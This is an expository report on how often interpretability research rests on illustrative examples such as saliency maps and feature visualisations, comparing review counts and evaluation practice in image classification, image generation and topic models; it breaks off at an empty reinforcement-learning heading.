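# Illustrative examples as evidence for interpretability methods: how often papers rely on them and what they can show

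## What an explanation of a neural network looks like, and what an example of one is

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Programmers write the steps, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers used in them, which are called weights. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs on a large set of training inputs are mostly right. The finished network may work very well, but people can't tell how it works by reading its weights.

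*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms a person can understand. The literature also calls these "explanation methods", and this report uses the two terms interchangeably. The method produces an explanation, which *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms people can understand.

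Many explanations concern a single neuron, which is one small calculation inside the network. A neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, $a_j = \rho(\sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j)$, where the $a_i$ are the incoming numbers, the $w_{ij}$ are the weights, $b_j$ is the constant and $\rho$ is the function. The result, $a_j$, is the neuron's activation. It is a single number that changes with the input, and anyone who has a copy of the network can read it off exactly. What it stands for, if anything, is much harder to establish. (An image network repeats the same calculation at every position in the picture. Researchers call the resulting grid of activations a channel, and often speak of the whole channel as one neuron.)

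### What papers display

A saliency map is a heatmap over an input, bright in the places that supposedly mattered to the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed such maps for an image classifier by measuring how much the score $S_c$ for a class $c$ would change if a pixel changed very slightly. This rate of change is a derivative, and its largest absolute value across the colour channels $k$ of the image $I$ gives the pixel's brightness, $M_{ij} = \max_k |\partial S_c / \partial I_{ijk}|$. Each map therefore describes the network's behaviour only for inputs very close to one image.

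A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes the procedure, which starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency static, so researchers add some, such as a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The resulting image therefore depends on both the neuron and the constraints. With the strongest kind of constraint, a learned model of what natural images look like, it can be unclear whether a given detail came from the neuron or the model.

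Top-activating examples are simpler to produce. A researcher runs a dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by how strongly they activate a neuron, and prints the top few. The reader then looks for what those inputs have in common. Unlike feature visualisations, these examples are real inputs, but Räuker and colleagues point out that they are limited to what the dataset contains.

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A paper can report the probe's accuracy or show its predictions on a handful of sentences. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that an ordinary probe gives no causal evidence that the network uses this information.

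Many neurons activate for unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a response to this problem. An SAE is a small two-layer network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning. Papers usually present an SAE feature as they would a neuron, with its top-activating examples and a short label.

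A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Papers normally show it as a diagram. In one circuit in *Zoom In*, a neuron that detects cars takes input from earlier neurons that detect wheels and windows. Its weights favour wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top.

A single output of any of these methods, such as a heatmap, a neuron with its top images, or a circuit diagram, is an illustrative example. The methods can produce far more examples than a paper has room for, so a few have to represent the rest. A saliency method yields one map per image and class, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports that one SAE for the language model GPT-4 has 16 million features.

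### Why there is usually no right answer to check against

Simonyan and colleagues trained their classifier on 1.2 million images, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes. They could measure its accuracy exactly because the separate test images were labeled too. Its top prediction was wrong for 39.7% of the test images, and for 17.7% the right label was not among its top five predictions. The labels are ground truth, meaning independently known right answers.

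Their heatmaps had no equivalent labels. A heatmap's label would have to identify the pixels the network relied on, and researchers computed heatmaps because nobody knew which pixels those were.

Simonyan and colleagues did test the maps numerically once. They converted each map into a box around the supposed object and entered the boxes in a localisation contest, where the method had an error rate of 46.4%. But the contest's reference boxes record where people see the object, and the network may not have used those same pixels. Simonyan and colleagues reasonably expected the two to coincide, but if a network recognised boats by the water around them, an accurate map would score badly.

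Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) turn this into a general objection in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Answers supplied by people do not help either, because they reflect what the model should do, and an explanation must also work for the model's mistakes.

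Researchers can set the weights of a small network by hand, or compile a known program into weights, and then check whether a method recovers what they put in. For a trained network, they have to rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the words an explanation highlights and seeing whether the output changes. Each test relies on its own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, notes that the results can differ from one task or model to another.

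### Plausible and faithful

An explanation's plausibility is how reasonable or convincing it seems to a person, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model does. When there is no ground truth, people may judge an explanation by whether it looks right, which measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers conflate plausibility with faithfulness, and that most do not say which one they are assessing.

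An explanation can be faithful to the model and still look wrong. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both were trained on the same standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. The neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but on some images the older classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, well away from the horse.

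About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag in the corner, which none of the people using the collection had noticed, and the older classifier had learned to rely on it. When the researchers cut the tag out, that classifier's evidence for "horse" weakened considerably, while the neural network's output barely moved. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits showed that the second heatmap was accurate and that the fault was in the classifier. A reader who saw only that heatmap might have concluded that the explanation method was broken. Nauta and colleagues explain that an odd-looking explanation may come from a fault in the model or in the explanation method, and that inspection does not distinguish them.

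The opposite case, a sensible-looking heatmap that doesn't reflect how the model works, is harder to notice because nobody has a reason to investigate it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an extreme version in which a system "explains" a text model by highlighting random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will find the explanations of correct answers more convincing, so they will trust the model at the right times and make better decisions than they would without the system, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached its answers.

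That system is fictional, but some published saliency methods have the same problem and give much the same heatmap even after the network's weights have been randomised. How much this matters depends on the use. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is unfaithful, being persuasive makes it more harmful.

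Both properties are matters of degree. An explanation short enough to read leaves things out, so it can't match the model exactly. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and for which inputs, instead of simply labeling it faithful or unfaithful. The SAE with 16 million features shows how large the mismatch can be. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Even if individual features were easy to read, together they missed much of what the model was doing.

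### Three jobs for an example

A paper may use a figure to communicate an idea, suggest a hypothesis or support a conclusion. The same figure can serve any of these purposes, depending on how the paper discusses it.

An example needs the least justification when it is used only to communicate. A reader who has never seen a saliency map needs to see one, and the clearest example is a good choice. Pictures can also serve as shorthand. Olah's lecture slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, use feature visualisations as "variable names" for neurons because a picture is easier to remember than a code like 4b:409. A name can be useful without describing the network accurately, but readers can easily mistake a descriptive name for a finding.

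One example may be enough to suggest a hypothesis. The horse classifier is the standard case, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) even says that an explanation can reveal such a fault from a single test image. (The literature calls these faults "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count.) This works only if someone looks at a revealing image. Lapuschkin and colleagues also inspected heatmaps by hand for all 20 classes in the collection and missed a second fault, this time in the neural network, which was recognising aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the image. They found it only when they used software to group the heatmaps by similarity across the whole dataset.

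Olah and colleagues defend this kind of exploratory work against the charge that it is too qualitative to be science. They point out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result, made by someone drawing what he saw through a microscope. This is a fair defence of exploratory observation, but first observations can still be wrong, and *Zoom In* does not suggest otherwise. It gives seven lines of argument for its claim that certain neurons detect curves, and feature visualisations and top-activating examples are two of them.

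An example is harder to justify when it is used as evidence that a method is faithful, or that a neuron does what its label says. Sharkey and colleagues hold that any description of a component is a hypothesis until someone has tested its predictions, and they criticise the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still find that researchers often validate methods by "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing". Olah and colleagues consider a feature visualisation together with top-activating examples to be quite a strong argument already, because the optimisation added everything in the synthetic image to raise the activation, and the real images show what the neuron responds to in practice. Sharkey and colleagues put less weight on top-activating examples, which show only a correlation and can suggest a convincing meaning even for an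 arbitrary combination of neurons.

*Feature Visualization* includes a picture, produced by a single optimisation run, of unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1. The picture shows eyes with edges curving downwards around them. The article says that someone who saw only this picture might infer that the neuron responds to the tops of dogs' heads. A figure caption would typically shorten that claim to "this is a dog detector".

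## How many papers rest on examples alone

Some papers that introduce an explanation method offer only pictures like this one as evidence that the method works. Surveys call such support "anecdotal evidence". Nauta and colleagues provide the best available count of how common it is.

In May 2021 the reviewers searched the proceedings of twelve leading computer science conferences, from 2014 to 2020, for titles containing words such as "explain" or "interpretable". The search returned 606 papers, or 494 after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and other companion pieces. Of those, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine learning model, and 312 of the 361 introduced a new method. The reviewers read the main text of each of these 312 papers and recorded how it evaluated the explanations. They did not count evidence about the underlying model, such as its accuracy.

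Of the 312 papers, 33% relied exclusively on anecdotal evidence, 58% reported some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a user study. These figures add up to 113%, so at least 13% of the papers had both a quantitative evaluation and a user study. Just under a quarter of the user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, recruited experts in the field where people would use the method.

The share of papers that relied on examples alone fell over the period, while the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly. The share with a user study stayed at around 20%. The comparison starts in 2016 because the search found only eight papers from the previous two years.

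### What the 33% covers

The reviewers ignored appendices, so they would have classed a paper as example-only if all its measurements were there, which may make the figure a little too high. Usually one person reviewed each paper. For 81 papers, many of them difficult cases, two people independently judged whether the paper belonged in the review, and they agreed on 68. That check did not cover the evaluation categories, but the first author rechecked those for every paper.

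A bigger limitation, which Nauta and colleagues acknowledge, is that the title search misses papers whose titles name a particular technique and don't mention explanation in general. It would have missed the titles *Feature Visualization* and *Zoom In*, and both papers appeared in a journal outside the twelve conferences. Of the methods the search did find, 64% explain a model's output for one input at a time. The 33% figure is therefore a better guide to papers about heatmaps than to papers about neurons and circuits.

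The figure also depends on the mix of conferences. At the more application-oriented ones, roughly half the papers relied on examples alone, compared with 20% to 30% at the more theoretical ones. Nauta and colleagues believe their selection is representative enough to extrapolate to the whole literature, but with differences this large, another set of conferences could easily have produced a noticeably different average.

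Quantitative evaluations do not always test faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues list twelve properties that a good explanation might have. One is correctness, their word for faithfulness. Another is coherence, which means agreement with people's prior knowledge and beliefs and is close to plausibility. Of the papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured only one of the twelve properties, often coherence.

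A typical coherence test resembles the localisation contest that Simonyan and colleagues entered. Such a test is better evidence than a few pictures, because the score covers a whole dataset and researchers can't pick the images that suit them, but it measures only plausibility. The share of papers with no evidence of faithfulness must therefore be higher than 33%, though the review does not give the figure.

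### Other counts, and why they disagree

Other reviewers got very different numbers, mainly because they examined different kinds of paper and counted different things. *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020) covers systems that give advice, such as medical expert systems and product recommenders. *Explainable Agents and Robots* (Anjomshoae, Najjar and colleagues, 2019) covers machines and software agents that explain their behaviour to people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is based on a search of a publication database for the whole field of explainable AI (XAI). *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saarela and Podgorelec, 2024) covers journal articles that apply explanation methods to practical problems such as cancer diagnosis. An often-cited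 figure also comes from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada.

| Review | Papers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada | Explainable AI in general, up to 2018 | 5% evaluated their method and quantified its relevance |
| Nunes and Jannach | 190 techniques and tools for advice-giving systems, from a 2016 search | 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples |
| Anjomshoae and colleagues | Explainable robots and software agents, up to 2019 | 32% had no evaluation, 59% only an informal user study, 9% a thorough evaluation |
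| Nauta and colleagues | 312 new explanation methods, 2014–2020 | 33% had examples only |
| Saarela and Podgorelec | 512 applications of explanation methods, 2021 to early 2024 | 58% had no evaluation, 20% anecdotal evidence, 19% metrics, 8% expert judgement |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on explainable AI | 0.7% tested explanations with people |

The age of the papers explains part of the spread. Nunes and Jannach included many medical expert systems from the 1980s and 1990s, which explained a decision by listing the rules that led to it. They also left out visualisations meant for data scientists, a category that would cover much of the research on neural networks.

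The definition of "evaluation" matters at least as much. Nauta and colleagues describe Adadi and Berrada's 5% as the share of papers that evaluated a method and quantified its relevance. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) describes the same 5% as the share with an "empirical evaluation", by which it means research with human participants. A paper that measured faithfulness by computer, with no participants, would count only under the first definition.

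The percentages for robots and agents also come from *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)*. In their own abstract, Anjomshoae and colleagues say only that a "considerable portion" of the papers were conceptual, lacked evaluations or dealt with simple scenarios. The percentages may be unreliable, because the overview misreports another review in the same passage. It gives 23% as the share of all research evaluated by domain experts, but Nauta and colleagues found that share among user studies only. Even if the percentages are right, an informal user study goes further than an illustrative example, because someone other than the authors has looked at the explanations.

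The 0.7% from Suh and colleagues is probably the least reliable figure in the table. It is about a thirtieth of the 22% of papers that Nauta and colleagues found to have user studies. Suh and colleagues looked for tests with people by searching titles and abstracts for phrases in which a word such as "human" or "user" comes just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". They read the 253 papers that matched, excluded 16 as off topic, and found a test with people in 128.

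Suh and colleagues' list of search phrases does not include "user study", a standard name for a test with people, so an abstract that used only that term would not have matched. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%, but the comparison with Nauta and colleagues suggests that the error could be larger, at least for leading conferences. Suh and colleagues' more useful finding is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers that did match, or 46%, had not tested their explanations with people.

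None of this measures how often papers rely on examples, because a paper can skip human participants and still test its method carefully. Suh and colleagues report that papers without human tests almost always give results on algorithmic performance, and only "at times a few exemplar outputs".

### Counts that go beyond 2020

Saarela and Podgorelec provide the closest thing to a recent count, but their sample is almost the opposite of Nauta and colleagues'. They excluded papers that introduced new methods without describing a specific application. In most of the remaining papers, researchers trained a model for a task, applied a standard explanation method, and published the resulting charts or heatmaps.

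According to the abstract, most of these studies rely on anecdotal evidence or expert opinion, but the article's figures show that most did not evaluate the explanations at all. The boundary between "no evaluation" and "anecdotal evidence" is also unclear. The reviewers could reasonably have put two articles with the same heatmap in different categories because only one included a remark that it looked sensible. It is safer to combine the categories. Allowing for some overlap between the percentages, roughly three quarters of the articles offered either no evaluation or examples alone. This does not show that standards have fallen since 2020, because these articles used explanation methods rather than proposing them.

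In a much smaller check, an interpretability researcher looked up every paper with "interpretability" in its title accepted in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. There were four, and in the researcher's judgement none connected its evaluation to anything of practical value. One called its results "obviously better" than the alternatives. Choosing papers by a fixed rule guards against picking the worst ones, but four is a small sample. If half of all interpretability papers met the standard, four chosen at random would all fail about one time in sixteen. The standard was also stricter than the one in the larger reviews, so a paper could report plenty of measurements and still fail.

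The most recent large review, *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), can't show how many papers rest on examples alone, because it includes only publications that introduce or use evaluation metrics. It identified 362 of these and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. In the introduction to a 2025 preprint of the review, Dembinsky and colleagues write that many studies still rely on anecdotal evidence and treat a good explanation as something "You'll know it when you see it". They give no new count to support this, and instead cite a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Kim and the reviews by Nauta and colleagues and by Saarela and Podgorelec.

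The gap is widest for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network and produces most of the research on circuits and SAE features. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications from 2024, compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". They explain that much of the mechanistic work appears on blogs and forums, which the databases do not list, and that many relevant papers never use the term. A review that starts from a database search will therefore miss much of this work. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited papers in this area, but they examined causal claims in a hand-picked sample and say that their results are not prevalence estimates.

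There appears to be no figure for 2021 to 2026 comparable to the 33%. If the earlier decline continued, the share at the same twelve conferences is now lower. For mechanistic interpretability, there is no older figure either.

### Whether examples are the most common form of evaluation

Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the papers in their sample relied on examples alone, while 58% had a quantitative evaluation. They did not measure how many papers showed examples at all or relied mainly on them.

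Most interpretability papers very probably rely on examples, if showing one is enough to count. Almost any paper about heatmaps will contain a heatmap, including those with the most thorough experiments, so a high count would not in itself be a criticism. None of these reviews counted how many papers show examples.

The share of papers that rely mainly on examples is the hardest to measure, because a reviewer would have to judge how much of each paper's argument depends on them. It must be at least 33%, since it includes every paper that offered only examples. Another 73 papers measured just one of the twelve properties, which brings the total to about 56% of the 312. Those 73 did not necessarily rely mainly on examples, because a single well-chosen test of faithfulness can be strong evidence, so the 56% is not an estimate of the share that did. Still, many of the evaluations counted in the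 58% were quite narrow.

Applied research is the only area in the counts where examples were the most common form of evaluation. Among the articles that Saarela and Podgorelec reviewed, 20% used anecdotal evidence and 19% used metrics. Publishing explanations without evaluating them was almost three times as common as either.

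## Why authors stop at examples, and what other areas of machine learning do

Reviewers expect a paper on a new image classifier to report its accuracy on a standard test set, but they have no standard measure to ask for when a paper introduces an explanation method. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) attribute this to researchers building methods before they had agreed what an explanation should achieve or how to tell whether it had.

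To support this, they had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and only 11% formally defined a goal for explanations. Some of the 44% that didn't claim to evaluate faithfulness may have measured something else, so this result can't be used to update the 33% from Nauta and colleagues. The percentages are also rough, because the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves and agreed with the language model on 88%, so its error rate may be about as large as the 11%.

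People who use explanation methods face the same uncertainty. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. When choosing a method, 53% considered how easy or well documented it was and 47% how popular it was, but only 29% cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, but if these answers are typical, good documentation will do more than careful testing to get a method adopted.

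### Pictures, costs and a free choice of measure

Morcos and Leavitt put much of the blame on pictures in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They argue that a striking image can make readers feel they understand something, whether or not the image is accurate, and they advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. They also compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already had in mind.

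One of their examples, which they credit to Ferenc Huszár, concerns a neuron that responds to random static. Suppose its activation is highest for the images most probable under a simple model of static, in which each of $d$ pixels varies independently around mid-grey with standard deviation $\sigma$. The most probable image is then a plain grey square. But almost no static looks like that, because a typical image lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the grey square, or $224\sigma$ for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. A feature visualisation could therefore show a grey square for a neuron that detects static, and anyone who saw only the square would name the neuron wrongly and see no sign of the mistake.

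Morcos and Leavitt argue from cases like this and do not measure how strongly pictures persuade people. But their account fits the history of saliency maps. Researchers used these maps for years before finding that some methods produce much the same map for a trained network as for one with random weights.

Authors also stop at examples because user studies take more time and money. Once the code works, a heatmap takes seconds to make, while a user study means designing a task, recruiting participants and often getting ethical approval. Only 11% of the papers in the language-model survey included one. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, anecdotally, that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slower and more expensive. They also note that such studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences. Participants cost the same there, so expectations and training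 must account for part of the difference. The time and expense of user studies also can't explain why a paper omits quicker tests, such as deleting the highlighted words.

Authors who do measure something can usually choose the metric. About 17% of the 617 papers proposed a new one, and Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the existing metrics into 41 groups. With so many available, an author can often find one on which a new method does well, even without meaning to. Morcos and Leavitt call such choices "researcher degrees of freedom", a term from psychology for the many small decisions about data and analysis that can push a study towards the result its authors hoped for. Reviewers who know this will give a self-chosen metric less weight, so authors have less reason to report one.

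The way people present research also favours striking examples. Computer vision papers often put a large picture on the first page, and authors naturally pick one that makes the point at a glance. Work with plenty of measurements does this too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which is about a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, opens with a video of a single game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first of the game's six levels, but OpenAI's model completed all six when run with the company's own settings. The game is clearly not typical, but showing it does little harm because the article also gives the overall change in score. A paper on an explanation method may open with a striking figure and give no such overall result.

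### The case for exploring first

Some researchers think it is too early to demand measurements. Stephen Casper, who studies interpretability, told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview for the podcast AXRP that the field was still largely "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers did not fully know what they were looking for. People in that position need to look at many things before deciding which ones matter. Once a field adopts a score, researchers will work to raise it, and if it measures the wrong thing, their work will quickly take the field in the wrong direction.

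Critics of the field accept much of this. Morcos and Leavitt call intuition an indispensable first step, and want researchers to use it to form hypotheses that a later experiment could refute. Moshkovitz and colleagues give three arguments for continuing with exploratory methods: many current methods may be too flawed to be worth putting on firm foundations; quick, informal methods can help practitioners now, while foundational work may take years; and deep learning itself advanced by trial and error, with theory still lagging behind.

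Moshkovitz and colleagues' answer to the point about deep learning is their most convincing. People who tinkered with image classifiers could see the error rate fall, so they could discard bad ideas without knowing why the good ones worked. People who tinker with explanation methods get no such signal. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues limit their criticism to methods presented as useful to somebody, and mostly exempt research that studies the insides of models for scientific understanding.

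Casper is less patient with that kind of research, although he agrees that it has value. He argued in the interview that exploration pays off only indirectly, and that nobody can tell whether it has paid off until someone applies the results. People had been making much the same case for basic science in interpretability since about 2017, he said, without particularly remarkable progress. (Casper is also one of the authors of the survey by Räuker and colleagues, which calls the status quo in interpretability "largely unproductive" and asks for more benchmarking, so the two criticisms are not independent.)

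The strength of this defence depends on how old the method is and how it is being used. The defence works well for a new kind of object, such as the features in the first sparse autoencoders, when nobody knew what to expect of them. It works less well for saliency maps, which have been around since at least 2013, and hardly at all for a hospital study that runs a standard method on a cancer classifier and reports the result. It also doesn't excuse authors from describing how they chose their examples, since they can record what they looked at even in exploratory work. The warning about premature metrics is more convincing, and two of the areas below provide good evidence for it.

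### Image classification

Papers on image classification show examples too. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) prints eight photographs, each with the five labels its network ranked most likely. Several of the network's mistakes look reasonable. But the paper also reports error rates on a test set, so readers don't have to judge the network from eight photographs.

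ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs, and its creators held an annual contest from 2010 to 2017. They gave every entrant the same set of about 1.2 million training images and a separate set of test images without the labels, then scored the entrants' predictions. Many specialists had doubted that neural networks would work well on realistic photographs. In 2012, a neural network's five best guesses missed the right label on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. The gap was large enough to settle those doubts, and by the following year most entrants were using neural networks.

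The contest worked because the organisers fixed the question and the images in advance and kept the answers secret. Entrants could not leave out difficult photographs or switch to a more favourable measure after seeing the results.

But people can cherry-pick scores as well as examples. The ImageNet challenge organisers limited each team to two submissions a week, because a team that tries many versions and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. In 2015 they found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used about 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, and they asked the team not to submit again for a year.

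Researchers across the field might similarly have fitted their methods to one set of test images through years of repeated use. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested this on new photographs, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers stayed in almost the same order. The original scores had therefore overstated how often a network would be right on new photographs, though they were still useful for comparing networks.

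### Image generation

Image generation is a closer parallel to interpretability because an image generator has no right answer to match. If someone asks it for a face, any realistic face will do, so for a long time papers relied heavily on pictures of the output. Researchers in this area also worried about how those examples were selected. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the kind of generator known as a GAN, which is trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. The caption under its samples describes them as random draws, "not cherry-picked".

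*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains why showing randomly drawn samples solves only part of the problem. A program that stored its training photographs and returned one at random would produce flawless samples without learning anything. Goodfellow and colleagues had guarded against this by printing the nearest training image beside some of their samples.

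The usual numerical alternative was the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability (strictly, the probability density) that a model assigns to real images it has not seen. Theis and colleagues showed that it could be just as misleading about the quality of the samples. Take a good model $p$ and mix it with pure noise $q$, so that the mixture draws from $p$ only 1% of the time. For any image $x$,

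$$\log\left[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\right] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100.$$

Since $\log 100$ is about 4.6, the mixture loses at most 4.6 units of log-likelihood. The total log-likelihood grows with the number of pixels, so even for small pictures, two reasonable models can easily differ by much more. A model whose samples are 99% noise can therefore outscore one whose samples all look fairly good.

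Researchers could not compute the likelihood of a GAN directly, so they estimated it by placing a small blur around each of a few thousand samples and checking how well the blurs covered the real images. Theis and colleagues tried this estimate on handwritten digits. A crude model that returned averages of similar training digits scored higher than actual digits from the dataset. Anyone choosing between generators by this estimate would have preferred the crude model to a perfect one, which is the danger that defenders of exploratory research worry about.

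Researchers then turned to scores that use an image classifier as the judge. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016). They ran each generated image $x$ through a network called Inception, which returns a probability $p(y|x)$ for each of 1,000 ImageNet labels $y$, and computed

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\right)\right),$$

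where $p(y)$ is the average of these probabilities over all the generated images and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two distributions differ. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images as a group cover many labels. Salimans and colleagues found that it agreed well with human judgements. But the formula does not compare the output with real photographs at all, and a generator that had memorised one clear picture for each label would get the maximum of 1,000. Barratt and Sharma set out several such faults in *A Note on the Inception Score* (2018).

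The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in 2017, does bring in real images. It takes the activations in a late layer of Inception for a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and compares their means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

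A lower distance is better. A generator that produces only one picture per label will now do badly, because its images vary too little. FID became the standard metric in the field, but Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues showed in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) that they could lower it considerably without improving the images, by selecting generated images whose ImageNet labels matched those of the real set. *Exposing Flaws of Generative Model Evaluation Metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reported a large comparison in which no existing metric correlated strongly with human ratings of realism.

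Papers still included pictures, but many authors began to label them. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), which introduced the face generator StyleGAN, has a page of faces described as "uncurated", meaning that nobody removed the failures. According to the rest of the caption, however, the authors had used a setting that makes unusual faces less likely. They switched it off when they computed FID, so the faces on the page came from a slightly different procedure than the score did.

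### Topic models

A topic model finds themes, called topics, in a large collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. Papers traditionally showed the most probable words from a few topics. A list such as "goal, team, match, league, coach" looks convincing, and readers supply the label "sport", much as they supply a label for a neuron when they see its top-activating examples.

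Authors also reported a number, usually the likelihood that the model assigned to unseen documents. Likelihood measures prediction, but people mostly used topic models to browse and summarise, and assumed that a model that predicted better would have more meaningful topics. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009).

They took the five most probable words in a topic and added an intruder, a word with low probability in that topic and high probability in another. Then they shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that did not belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone will pick "apple". If the topic's own words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and about one in six will be right by luck. The proportion who find the intruder therefore measures whether the topic means anything to people. A second test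 did the same with whole topics. People saw the beginning of a document and four topics, three to which the model had assigned high probability in that document and one to which it had assigned low probability, and tried to pick the intruder.

Chang and colleagues paid online workers to do these tasks for three kinds of topic model, using articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia. The models that predicted unseen documents better often had topics that made less sense to people. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to appear together, generally had better likelihood but did worse on the intruder tests. Part of its worse result may come from the tests themselves, as Chang and colleagues acknowledged, because an intruder from one topic may not look out of place in a closely related one.

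After this, researchers paid much more attention to whether topics were coherent. Paying people to judge every experiment was inconvenient, so researchers developed automatic scores based on how often a topic's top words occur near each other in a large body of text. These scores agreed with human judgments reasonably well on older models. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison on newer neural models and found that some models scored higher than others even when human judges saw no clear difference. Researchers had again been relying on a measure that had not been checked against human judgment for the models they were evaluating.

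An intruder test would work for neurons and SAE features with little change. A researcher could mix one unrelated image in with a neuron's top-activating examples and see whether people can find it. The result would mean less than it does for a topic model, because it would measure plausibility but not faithfulness. A topic is its list of word probabilities, so the list is faithful to the model by definition and only has to make sense to a reader. But a neuron's top images may have an obvious theme even if the neuron also responds to other things or the network makes little use of it.

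### Reinforcement learning

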